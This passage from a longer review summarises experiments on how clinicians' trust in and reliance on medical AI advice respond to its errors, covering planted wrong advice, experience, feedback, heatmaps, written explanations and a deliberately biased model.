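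An AI error also seems to reduce trust more when it contradicts a pharmacist who was right. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) gave 50 pharmacists the same kind of task with two versions of an AI. The first showed its advice from the start, while the second let the pharmacist decide first and showed a message only if it disagreed. When the second version wrongly rejected a bottle that the pharmacist had correctly accepted, trust fell by 2.1 points more than when the first version gave the same kind of wrong advice. It fell by 7.3 points more than when the pharmacist had made the same mistake as the AI and so saw no message. The 7.3-point estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 13.7), probably because a pharmacist and the AI seldom made the same mistake on the same bottle.

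Yang and colleagues had found a hint of this pattern in the laboratory. The pattern matters most for experienced clinicians, since most of the AI errors they notice will be wrong challenges to a sound decision. The mistakes in this experiment were understandable. They were the AI's own errors, not planted ones, and in 93% of them it had confused two pills of the same colour and shape. Errors on easy cases did the most damage in laboratory studies, so an AI that mistook a white tablet for a blue capsule might have lost much more trust.

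Both pharmacy experiments contained far more errors than the AI would normally make. It identifies about 98.5% of pills correctly, but the researchers chose images on which it failed much more often, to produce enough errors to study. The average community pharmacy in the United States dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*). If the AI checked all of them at its normal accuracy, staff would meet fewer than 20 errors a week, typically after dozens of correct recommendations in a row. An error might then shock pharmacists more than it did in the experiments, or they might have stopped checking closely enough to notice it. Strong and colleagues call for longer studies of clinicians in real work, which could show how trust responds to errors this rare.

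### Why participants accepted advice that they trusted less

Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study accepted half of the wrong advice despite their lower trust. At the fifth case, where average trust dropped to about 3.5, 28 of the 68 participants accepted the recommendation. The researchers suggest that what clinicians report may differ from what they do.

The size of the ratings helps explain the result. For a nurse with up to ten years' experience, judging one of the easier cases midway through series A, the statistical model's estimate of trust is about 4.8 for correct advice and about 4.0 for wrong advice, which is the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. People who neither trust nor distrust a recommendation, but have to accept or reject it, will probably split about evenly. Trust can fall a long way before someone distrusts the advice or changes their decision.

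The averages could also arise if every participant acted on their own trust rating. If half of the participants found a wrong recommendation convincing and accepted it, while the other half found it unconvincing and rejected it, average trust would drop and acceptance would be 50%. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether a participant's trust in a recommendation predicted their decision about it, so the experiment doesn't establish that anyone accepted advice they distrusted. Participants also decided whether to accept each recommendation before rating their trust in it, and one of the three items in the trust score was how likely they were to act on it. Both features would tend to make the ratings more consistent with the decisions.

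Participants' knowledge may have mattered more than their trust in the AI. Most were nurses, who don't ordinarily diagnose patients on their own. The gap between trust in correct advice and trust in incorrect advice was 0.70 points wider among participants with more than ten years' experience than among less experienced ones. It was 0.33 points narrower on cases that participants found difficult. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of a small sample, but they fit the idea that people accept bad advice when they can't tell it is bad.

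The scoring also gave participants little reason to abandon the AI. Someone who accepted all 21 recommendations would have lost ten points, and someone who rejected them all would have gained ten, so participants could score well only by judging each case separately. The four correct recommendations at the start may have encouraged acceptance too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. The radiologists' accuracy then fell steeply when a suggestion was wrong.

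The pharmacists could check the AI's advice more easily, because they could compare two pictures on the same screen. Lester and colleagues report that, among the 30 pharmacists in the 2025 trust experiment, those who saw only the AI's recommendation accepted 23% of the bottles it approved that contained the wrong drug, and those who also saw the certainty chart accepted 17%. Without any AI, pharmacists accepted 19% of bottles with the wrong drug, so the AI's wrong approvals led to few additional mistakes.

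Wrong rejections had a larger effect. Pharmacists working alone rejected about 5% of correctly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly recommended rejection, they rejected 19% without the chart and 14% with it. They still followed far less of the wrong advice than participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study did, and over the whole session they were correct slightly more often with the AI (93% to 94%) than without it (91%).

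The pharmacists also trusted their AI more, rating it 70 to 77 out of 100 on average, while wrong advice in the vignettes was rated near the middle of the scale. The two scales aren't interchangeable, and the tasks and professions differed. But if low trust were what protects clinicians from bad advice, the pharmacists should have followed more of it. Being able to check the advice seems to have protected them better.

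### When nobody reveals the answer

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues gave 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, mostly in the United Kingdom and Ireland, three X-ray examinations each of the arm or hand. Participants first decided whether they saw anything abnormal. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and finally the AI's verdict with its confidence as a percentage. The researchers never told them which diagnoses were right. The AI had done well on images from the dataset that the team had used to develop it, but it was right on only 12 (57%) of the 21 hospital examinations from which the researchers drew the study's cases.

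Participants rated their trust from 0 to 5. Among students, trust fell from 4.1 before they saw any output to 3.4 at the end, and among qualified radiographers it fell from 3.9 to 3.2. Ten students and six radiographers dropped out before the final rating, which could have distorted the comparison but can't explain the whole fall. Even if all ten missing students had started at 5, the remaining 44 would have started at about 3.9, and their trust would still have fallen by half a point. The same calculation for the radiographers also gives a fall of half a point.

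It is harder to tell what participants were reacting to. Some of the AI's mistakes were probably visible. For example, it reported no abnormality, with 99.3% confidence, on an examination that showed one. But participants weren't given the correct answers, so they could judge the AI only by whether it agreed with their own readings, which were unreliable. Before seeing any AI output, they were right on about 52% of their decisions, perhaps partly because more than 40% of them did the test on a mobile phone.

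Participants' disagreement with the AI was a poor guide to whether it was wrong. Their unaided readings were right about 49% of the time when the AI was right, and about 62% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, they would have disagreed with the AI in slightly more than half of the cases, and the AI would have been right in about half of those disagreements. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers scored participants on each image and the AI on each examination. Still, participants probably lost some trust in the AI over verdicts that were correct. With three examinations each, about one participant in six would by chance have seen only examinations that the AI got right, and so would have had no real errors to react to.

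Rainey and colleagues had no comparison group that used an accurate AI, which would have shown how much of the fall in trust came from errors. Participants hadn't yet used the program when they gave their first rating, so it can only have reflected what they expected of AI. Their later ratings were of a particular product, with heatmaps that often confused people. Enthusiasm for AI might decline once people use almost any real system. Expectations may also have changed since the researchers collected their data between March and November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT.

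Trust fell even though the AI helped participants, whose accuracy rose from 52% before any AI output to 61% after they had seen its verdict. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy dropped from 59% to 49% among students and from 69% to 64% among qualified radiographers. The students, who rated the AI higher throughout, also said more often that its verdict had changed their minds (33% of the time, against 19% for the radiographers). In this comparison, higher trust went with greater reliance on the AI and a larger loss of accuracy when it was wrong.

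### When physicians see only whether patients recover

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave participants evidence closer to what medical practice provides. They recruited 223 physicians online for two experiments. Each physician imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug and saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. An AI had labelled 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

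The AI's labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the experiment with an effective drug, which 105 physicians completed, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. A physician who noticed this would have given everyone the drug, but the physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labeled high-sensitivity and 56% of those labeled low-sensitivity. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the high-sensitivity label and 51 for the low-sensitivity label, when the correct answer was 50 for both. They rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable".

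The physicians' own decisions helped hide the error. The table shows the average number of patients a physician would have seen in each group, given how often the physicians prescribed the drug.

| AI's label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity (30 patients) | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
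| Low sensitivity (30 patients) | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 14.4 |

Among treated patients, 70% recovered whether the AI had labeled them high-sensitivity or low-sensitivity. Overall, nearly two-thirds of the patients with the high-sensitivity label recovered, against fewer than half of the others, entirely because physicians withheld the drug more often from patients with the low-sensitivity label. This less frequent treatment led to about five fewer recoveries among the 30 patients with that label. A physician who kept only a rough count of recoveries would have thought the labels were accurate. To discover the error, a physician had to compare recovery among treated patients only.

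In the other experiment, with 118 physicians, Vinas and colleagues made the drug useless, with 70% of patients recovering whether or not they received it. About 21 of the 30 patients in each group would therefore have recovered, so a rough count of recoveries would no longer have supported the labels. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of patients with the high-sensitivity label and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both.

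The researchers describe this as an illusion of causality. When treatment and recovery are both common, they often coincide, and people credit the treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway. The average physician left only six or seven patients with the high-sensitivity label untreated, and so had few chances to notice that patients recover equally well without the drug.

Several features of the task made the AI easier to believe. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, so they had no clinical grounds for doubting it. They received no information about how the AI had been tested, and Vinas and colleagues think the physicians probably assumed it had been validated. The researchers also note that most physicians learn to work within established classifications and protocols and to depart from them only for a strong reason. On a ward, a patient's history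 and test results might have given the physicians such a reason.

The rating of 3.65 comes from a single question that the researchers asked at the end of the experiment with the effective drug and left out of the other experiment. It shows that trust was above the midpoint after 60 patients, but not whether trust had fallen during the experiment. Physicians who rated the AI as less reliable followed its labels about as closely as those who rated it highly. If these ratings are a fair measure of trust, a hospital could not have identified the physicians most influenced by the AI by asking them how much they trusted it.

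### How an error becomes an observed one

Trust fell most clearly where participants could tell which cases the AI had got wrong. The pharmacists had two pictures to compare and a message confirming what was in the bottle. The nurses read recommendations that didn't fit the patient described. The radiographers could sometimes see an abnormality on an X-ray that the AI called normal. But in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, no single patient's outcome could show that a label was wrong. A patient labeled high-sensitivity might take the drug and not recover, but 30% of treated patients did not recover anyway. The error appeared only in the overall pattern, so the physicians would have needed to keep separate tallies to find it.

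Many clinical systems estimate probabilities. If a system gives a patient a 20% risk of deteriorating and the patient stays well, the estimate was neither right nor wrong for that patient. A nurse who acts on a correct warning may also prevent the harm, which makes the warning look false. Clinicians who use a nodule detector will therefore see a lot of errors, many of them trivial, while those who use a badly calibrated risk score may never see one.

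Apart from feedback, the experiments also differ in the participants' professions and tasks, how the researchers asked about trust, and the AIs' error rates, which varied widely. A direct test would give two groups the same cases and advice and tell only one group the correct answers. None of these researchers did that, so the effect of feedback on clinicians' trust can only be inferred by comparing separate studies.

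Feedback also has limits in teaching clinicians to recognise errors. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants learned the correct answer in every case, but the gap between their trust in right and wrong advice did not measurably widen over the 21 cases. The feedback showed that the AI was often wrong, which is a reason to be more cautious in general, but not which features of a recommendation should have raised doubts. Each case also concerned a new patient, so participants may have learned much about how often the AI failed but little about when it was likely to fail.

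Training could show clinicians some of the errors they rarely see in daily work. Rainey and colleagues recommend showing staff cases on which an AI fails, and suspect that manufacturers' demonstrations may not include them. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, similarly suggest a calibration phase in which clinicians work through test cases selected to reveal a system's strengths and weaknesses. These cases have to include far more errors than clinicians will meet in practice, for the same reason that the pharmacy researchers had to lower their AI's accuracy. A pharmacist who trains on an AI that fails one time in five, then uses one that fails one time in 65, will start with much less trust than its accuracy warrants unless someone also explains the real error rate.

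## Experiments on whether clinicians recognise wrong advice

Errors in AI advice affect clinicians' trust only when clinicians notice them. Researchers have mostly tested whether they do by planting errors in the advice and counting how often clinicians accept them. The share accepted has ranged from less than a fifth, when the advice was plainly dangerous, to about three quarters.

### Plausible errors and extreme ones

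In *Do as AI say*, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays. The physicians often look at such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short patient history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both were described as performing on par with experts in the field. Six of the eight diagnoses were right, and the researchers wrote plausible false findings to support the two wrong ones.

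Participants could accept the suggested diagnosis, accept it with a slight change, or reject it and give their own. The researchers counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, whatever the participant proposed instead, so the score is a fairly direct measure of whether participants recognised the error. Among radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong diagnoses and 28% accepted both. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected both and 42% accepted both. The rest rejected one of the two, so radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%.

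The researchers call those who accepted both errors "susceptible" and conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible. Two cases are too few to show this. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of catching each error, about a quarter would have caught both and a quarter neither, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics in the study, such as years of practice or attitude to AI, significantly predicted who would accept wrong advice.

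Participants also rated the quality of the advice from 1 to 7, based on whether they agreed with it, found it useful, trusted its source and would consult that source again. Radiologists rated wrong advice about one point lower than right advice, and the other physicians about 0.4 points lower. Many radiologists evidently had some doubts, but not enough to reject the diagnosis.

Seeing the advice before settling on their own reading of the X-ray probably made the errors harder for participants to notice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about later research on clinicians and lay people, reports that clinicians deferred to an AI more often when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement.

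Physicians caught far more errors when the errors were extreme. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward in London, with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. An AI screen then showed suggested doses, which the researchers had invented. Four of the six suggestions were safe, and the other two were far too high or too low.

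The physicians could revise their doses or ask for a senior opinion. They also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If requests for a senior opinion count as catching the error, they caught 92% of the unsafe ones. They neither stopped nor questioned about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

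Physicians were sometimes influenced by an unsafe dose even after recognising it as unsafe. They changed their own prescriptions in 46% of all trials after seeing the AI's doses. Their vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Their fluid doses shifted half as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by the unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help. In one of the two unsafe scenarios, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind, and two physicians, both juniors, accepted an unsafe dose they had first stopped.

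Festor and colleagues warn that their deliberately extreme definition of "unsafe" may have inflated the stopping rate. The physicians also worked without time pressure and knew that the AI had done well on past records but had no results yet from prospective testing. These conditions would have encouraged them to check its advice.

This experiment doesn't show that trust drops sharply while a system performs within expected bounds, although Strong and colleagues cite it as one of two that do. Physicians rated how far they agreed with each recommendation and how confident they were in their own doses, but the paper reports no rating of trust after an error. Nor does it compare how physicians treated safe advice before and after they had seen an unsafe dose. A physician can stop one absurd dose and still trust the next recommendation as much as before. The other experiment, Rainey and colleagues'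 radiography study, recorded a fall in trust, but its AI performed much worse than expected from its earlier results, so it also gives the claim little support.

### Errors that clinicians share with the AI

Clinicians can also miss an error because they have made the same one. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, could count such cases because they asked 223 dermatologists for a judgement before showing them any advice. The dermatologists rated each of 24 skin lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. It was wrong on five lesions, and the dermatologists didn't learn which until the end.

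The dermatologists made 1,115 judgements in which the AI's advice was wrong. In 546 of them, or 49%, the dermatologist's first answer was also wrong. In 487 the dermatologist had the right answer and kept it, and in 82 the dermatologist changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. The researchers counted any rating from 41 to 60 as wrong, so the 546 include some cases where the dermatologist was undecided. Even so, dermatologists were wrong before seeing the advice far more often than they abandoned a right answer because of it.

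By these counts, dermatologists who started with the right answer resisted wrong advice 86% of the time. Most of this resistance probably came from seldom changing their minds at all, rather than from vigilance. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%), slightly less often than they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one (14%). The researchers did find a little more reliance on correct advice when they measured the weight on advice, but the averages for correct and wrong advice both round to 0.1, and the AI raised the dermatologists' accuracy by only about one percentage point.

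Other physicians have been easier to persuade, whether the advice was right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with help from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They adopted the model's correct answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong, and kept their own correct answer 65% of the time when the model was wrong. They resisted errors less than the dermatologists did but gained much more from the advice, and their overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

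Clinicians may find an AI's own mistakes harder to recognise than errors inserted by researchers. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI disagreed with the reference standard in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of the cases where it reported one that wasn't there. Küper and colleagues chose their AI's errors at random, whereas a real system may fail on the blurred or unusual images that people also find hard.

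### Whether it matters that the wrong advice comes from an AI

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan to measure how far physicians defer to ChatGPT. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional references. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians, and left the recommendations unchanged for the rest.

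*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Three physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants given unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

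These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, physicians given flawed advice still named the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. Some had noticed the error, and others had probably never looked at it, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

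Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any wrong information would have this effect. The trial didn't test this, because no group received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague. It also had no group without advice, so the 14 points combine the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. The trial therefore doesn't show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

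*Do as AI say* included something close to the missing comparison, and its result supports the objection. The same wrong diagnosis misled participants about as much when it was attributed to a physician, Dr Johnson, as when it was attributed to an AI, CHEST-AI. Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when they believed it came from an AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. If wrong advice misleads people because it looks credible, regardless of its source, then over-reliance is a better name than automation bias for what Qazi and colleagues measured.

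There are two reasons not to press the objection further. First, the advice in *Do as AI say* came from human experts under both labels, so the experiment tested the effect of the source's name but not of a chatbot's writing style. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that the fluent, assured language of these systems makes people more likely to accept their errors, though none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. Second, the objection concerns the cause of the 14-point gap, not its size. A hospital that gives its staff a chatbot adds a new source of wrong information, and this is no less harmful to patients if a bad textbook would have misled staff just as much.

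What would help depends on why physicians accept wrong advice. If they can't tell that it is wrong, general scepticism about AI will do little to help. A later trial with planted errors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that physicians scored 7.6 points higher when the screen showed warning cues about ChatGPT's accuracy, both in general and on the case at hand. Those physicians seem to have known enough to correct some errors once prompted to look.

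### Experience, difficulty and the size of the error

Experienced clinicians generally accept less wrong advice than beginners, but they still accept a good deal of it. The clearest comparison is the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. In that experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product.

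| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test using only correct advice would not have shown the difference between them. The most experienced group was best at resisting wrong suggestions, but its accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points.

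Smaller differences in training can also matter. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared how doctors at two stages of radiology training read breast images. Misleading AI output nearly halved the early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancers, but the accuracy of advanced trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. The early-stage trainees' errors were partly due to lack of skill, because they chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of the cancers even when the AI's output was correct.

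Experienced clinicians may resist wrong AI advice without being better at recognising it. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists with more years in practice trusted the AI less, relied on it less and resisted its wrong advice more, but they were no more accurate, before or after seeing the advice. A clinician who ignores an AI rejects its correct advice as well as its errors. Jackson and colleagues found a similar pattern in their review. Experienced clinicians as a group trusted AI less than their juniors, who had more to gain from it, but individual clinicians often could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

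Junior doctors can guard against some wrong advice by asking for help. In the intensive care simulation, physicians with less than five years' experience stopped 79% of unsafe doses and their seniors stopped 83%, a difference that chance could explain. But the juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials, and the seniors in 28%. Counting those requests, the juniors caught 94% of the unsafe doses and the seniors 91%. This helps only when a senior is available, which may not be the case on a night shift.

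Experience is less help in recognising wrong advice when the case is difficult. In *Do as AI say*, physicians did relatively well on one easy X-ray whether the advice was right or wrong. Wrong advice affected their performance much more on two X-rays with abnormalities in places readers often overlook, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. To reject the advice, a physician had to know about these blind spots and go back to search them.

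*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) found that its AI model gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases. In a later test on complex cases, physicians working without the AI chose the best treatment only 47% of the time. Physicians are therefore a weak safeguard in such cases, because the model is more likely to be wrong and they are least able to check it.

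The form of an error seems to matter at least as much as the clinician's experience. Seniority changed the acceptance of wrong advice by about four percentage points in the intensive care simulation, 12 points in *Do as AI say* and 26 points in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. In the experiment with 46 physicians and a language model, those who had started with the right answer resisted 92% of wrong advice without a supporting citation, but only 35% of wrong advice with one. This 57-point gap is the largest of the four, although the two sets of answers may also have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the question. An error is easiest to notice when any competent colleague would see it as wrong, and a respectable reference makes that less likely. The low acceptance of extreme doses in the simulated ward fits this explanation.

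### Which errors enter a clinician's error history

Without feedback, clinicians can judge the AI only by whether it agrees with them. Küper and colleagues' counts show what kind of record clinicians build up this way. The table sorts all 5,352 judgements by whether the dermatologist's final answer matched the AI's.

| | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Dermatologist finally disagreed with the AI** | 490 (44%) | 1,251 (30%) |
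| **Dermatologist finally agreed with the AI** | 625 (56%) | 2,986 (70%) |

The dermatologists disagreed with the AI 1,741 times, and the AI was wrong in only 490 of those cases. Someone who treated every disagreement as an AI error would have estimated the AI's accuracy at about 67%, but it was actually 79%. The scoring exaggerates the problem because it counts undecided dermatologists as disagreeing with right advice and agreeing with wrong advice. Even so, a dermatologist in this experiment could easily have counted more imaginary errors than real ones and missed more than half of the AI's actual mistakes.

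Clinicians made the same kind of misjudgement with images of the ear. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the AI's diagnosis in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own, and were right in only 33 of those. Professors rejected it most often, in 34% of disagreements, and were right in 11 of their 26 rejections. Junior residents were right in 8 of their 48. Experienced clinicians who disagree with an AI more often will also see more apparent errors, which may be one reason they trust it less.

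Outside the laboratory, clinicians mostly notice gross errors, such as a dose far outside normal practice, and errors that contradict something they firmly know. Many of these will be on easy cases, where errors damaged trust most in the experiments. Clinicians miss errors that are plausible, that occur on hard cases or that they have also made themselves. A system that makes one absurd suggestion a month could therefore lose more trust than one that is often subtly wrong, even if the second harms more patients.

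Some of the errors that clinicians miss are discovered later, when a biopsy result arrives, a colleague rereads the scan or the patient returns with the disease. Others are never discovered, such as the useless drug-sensitivity labels that physicians followed in Vinas and colleagues' experiments. A late discovery changes a clinician's trust in the AI only if the clinician who accepted the advice learns of the error and still remembers that the advice came from the AI.

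## Experiments that vary explanations and accuracy

Regulators have called for AI systems to come with explanations, partly to help clinicians catch errors, and many clinicians say they want them. But if clinicians' trust depends more on the performance they see than on explanations, they will have little trust in a system that is often wrong, even with explanations, and will trust an accurate system without them. A fair test has to vary explanations and accuracy independently.

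### A design that could test the claim

Suppose 200 clinicians judge the same 40 cases with help from an AI. The AI is right 90% of the time for half of the clinicians and 60% of the time for the other half. Within each half, some see an explanation with every recommendation and others see only the recommendation. For each case, the clinicians make a decision before seeing the advice and a final one afterwards, rate their trust, and then learn the right answer, so they can see how the AI is performing. Their average trust at the end, out of 100, might look like this (the figures are invented).

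| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right 90% of the time** | 70 | 74 |
| **AI right 60% of the time** | 45 | 55 |

Here, trust is 22 points higher on average for the more accurate AI, and explanations add 7 points. Explanations raise trust by 10 points for the less accurate AI but only 4 for the more accurate one, the opposite of what a hospital would want.

The figures of 22 and 7 depend on what the researchers chose to compare. If the two AIs had been right 90% and 85% of the time, accuracy might have mattered less than explanations. The claim that trust follows performance more than explanations is therefore meaningful only for the range of systems and explanations that hospitals actually choose between. These experiments are also hard to compare because researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use, according to *The Belief Update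 Gate* (2026).

*Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design, but with lay people and legal cases. Participants estimated the jail time in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. Some had an accurate AI and others an inaccurate one. In each group, some saw human-like explanations and others saw abstract ones.

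Trust and reliance were significantly higher with the accurate AI, and trust in it grew over the 20 cases. The style of explanation mattered less. Human-like explanations increased reliance only when the AI was accurate, and *It seems smart but it acts stupid*, the team's first report of the experiment, reports that they had no general effect on trust. A replication gave similar results. Reliance did not decline over time, so the difference in reliance between the two AIs probably appeared early. Trust and reliance on earlier cases each predicted the other on later cases.

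These results support the claim, but everyone in Kahr and colleagues' experiment saw some kind of explanation. The experiment compared two styles of explanation, so it can't show the effect of adding one to a bare recommendation. Lay people judging sentences also have little knowledge to check an explanation against, whereas clinicians often have some.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant saw written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients whose lungs were failing, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They judged two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, and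 then six with an AI model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps over the X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The table gives the change in clinicians' accuracy from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

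| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Clinicians were about 14 percentage points less accurate with the biased model than with the standard one, whether or not they saw heatmaps. Adding a heatmap changed their accuracy by about two points at most. Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point increase in harm to a 7.2-point reduction, so a modest benefit remains possible.

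The 14-point gap in diagnostic accuracy exists because clinicians went on using a biased model. A clinician who had noticed the bias and ignored the model would have stayed near 73%, so the gap does not show that performance matters much more than explanations. Clinicians' reliance followed the model's performance poorly, and the heatmaps, which should have made the fault obvious, did not help much. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patient did not have, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had expected participants to notice that the model was using the wrong parts of the X-ray.

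Heatmaps have also added little when an AI's advice was mostly good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated this study among the more reliable in a weak field, where only eight papers (15.7%) had a low risk of bias.

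### Written explanations for right and wrong advice

Written explanations seem to have more influence than heatmaps. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested written explanations on 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students in Wuhan, China. Each student read 15 cases from a bank of exam questions and divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs, according to how likely each was to be correct. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a large language model, and divided the points again. Students earned more for themselves and for a patient charity the closer they came to the correct answer.

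The model was right on 73.4% of the question bank, and the students answered 61.7% of a separate set correctly without help. About half the students saw only the model's recommendation, and the others also saw its reasoning. The table shows the average share of points the students finally gave to the correct drug.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation only** | 87.4% | 14.3% |
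| **Recommendation and explanation** | 93.7% | 9.4% |
| **Effect of the explanation** | +6.3 points | −4.9 points |

The researchers call this the AI transparency paradox, and explain it with a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In simplified form, a student who gave a drug the probability *p* before the AI recommended it should afterwards give it this probability:

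*p* × 0.73 × *w* / (*p* × 0.73 × *w* + (1 − *p*) × 0.27 / 4)

The 0.73 is the AI's accuracy, and the 0.27 is its error rate, which the model spreads evenly over the other four drugs. *w* is the additional weight that a persuasive explanation gives the recommendation. For a student who ignores the explanation, *w* is 1.

A student might start with 40 points on drug A, 30 on drug B and 10 on each of the others. If the AI recommends B, a student who updates correctly raises B to 82 points and lowers A to 10. If an explanation doubles the weight of the advice (*w* = 2), B rises to 90 and A falls to 6. The extra weight helps if B is the right drug and hurts if A is. Because *w* is the same in both cases, the student is no better at telling good advice from bad.

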